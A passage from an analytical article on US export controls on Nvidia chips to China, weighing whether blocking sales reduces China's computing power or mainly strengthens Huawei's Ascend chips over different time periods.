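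But Beijing might not have pushed so hard without the controls. Although the Chinese government has subsidised its chip industry since well before 2022, forcing companies to give up a much better product is expensive. After Washington banned chips, allowed them and banned them again, it became easier to argue that relying on Nvidia was the greater risk. Beijing's policy is therefore partly a result of the controls, though it also pushes Chinese companies away from Nvidia on its own.

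### Different effects over time

Both sides could be right about different periods. As long as Huawei can sell every chip it makes, an H200 sold to China mostly adds to the country's computing power rather than replacing an Ascend chip, so blocking the sale leaves Chinese developers with less of it. If Chinese factories eventually make enough good chips, an Nvidia sale would more often take a customer from Huawei, and blocking it would do China little harm and help Huawei.

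The first period is likely to last several years, because Chinese HBM production is growing slowly and Huawei itself expects supply to stay short until about 2029 or later. The November rule will probably deepen the shortage, because laboratories that lose access to rented Nvidia chips will turn to Huawei, which is already sold out. The rule will also give them another reason to adapt their software to Huawei's Ascend chips.

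How long the shortage lasts depends mainly on the controls on chipmaking equipment and memory. A government could keep those strict and still allow some sales of finished Nvidia chips. This would reduce the pressure to switch to Chinese chips without helping Chinese factories expand, but it would give China more computing power immediately. People who expect the next few years of AI development to be decisive will find that unacceptable, while those who expect a competition lasting decades may worry more about a stronger Huawei.
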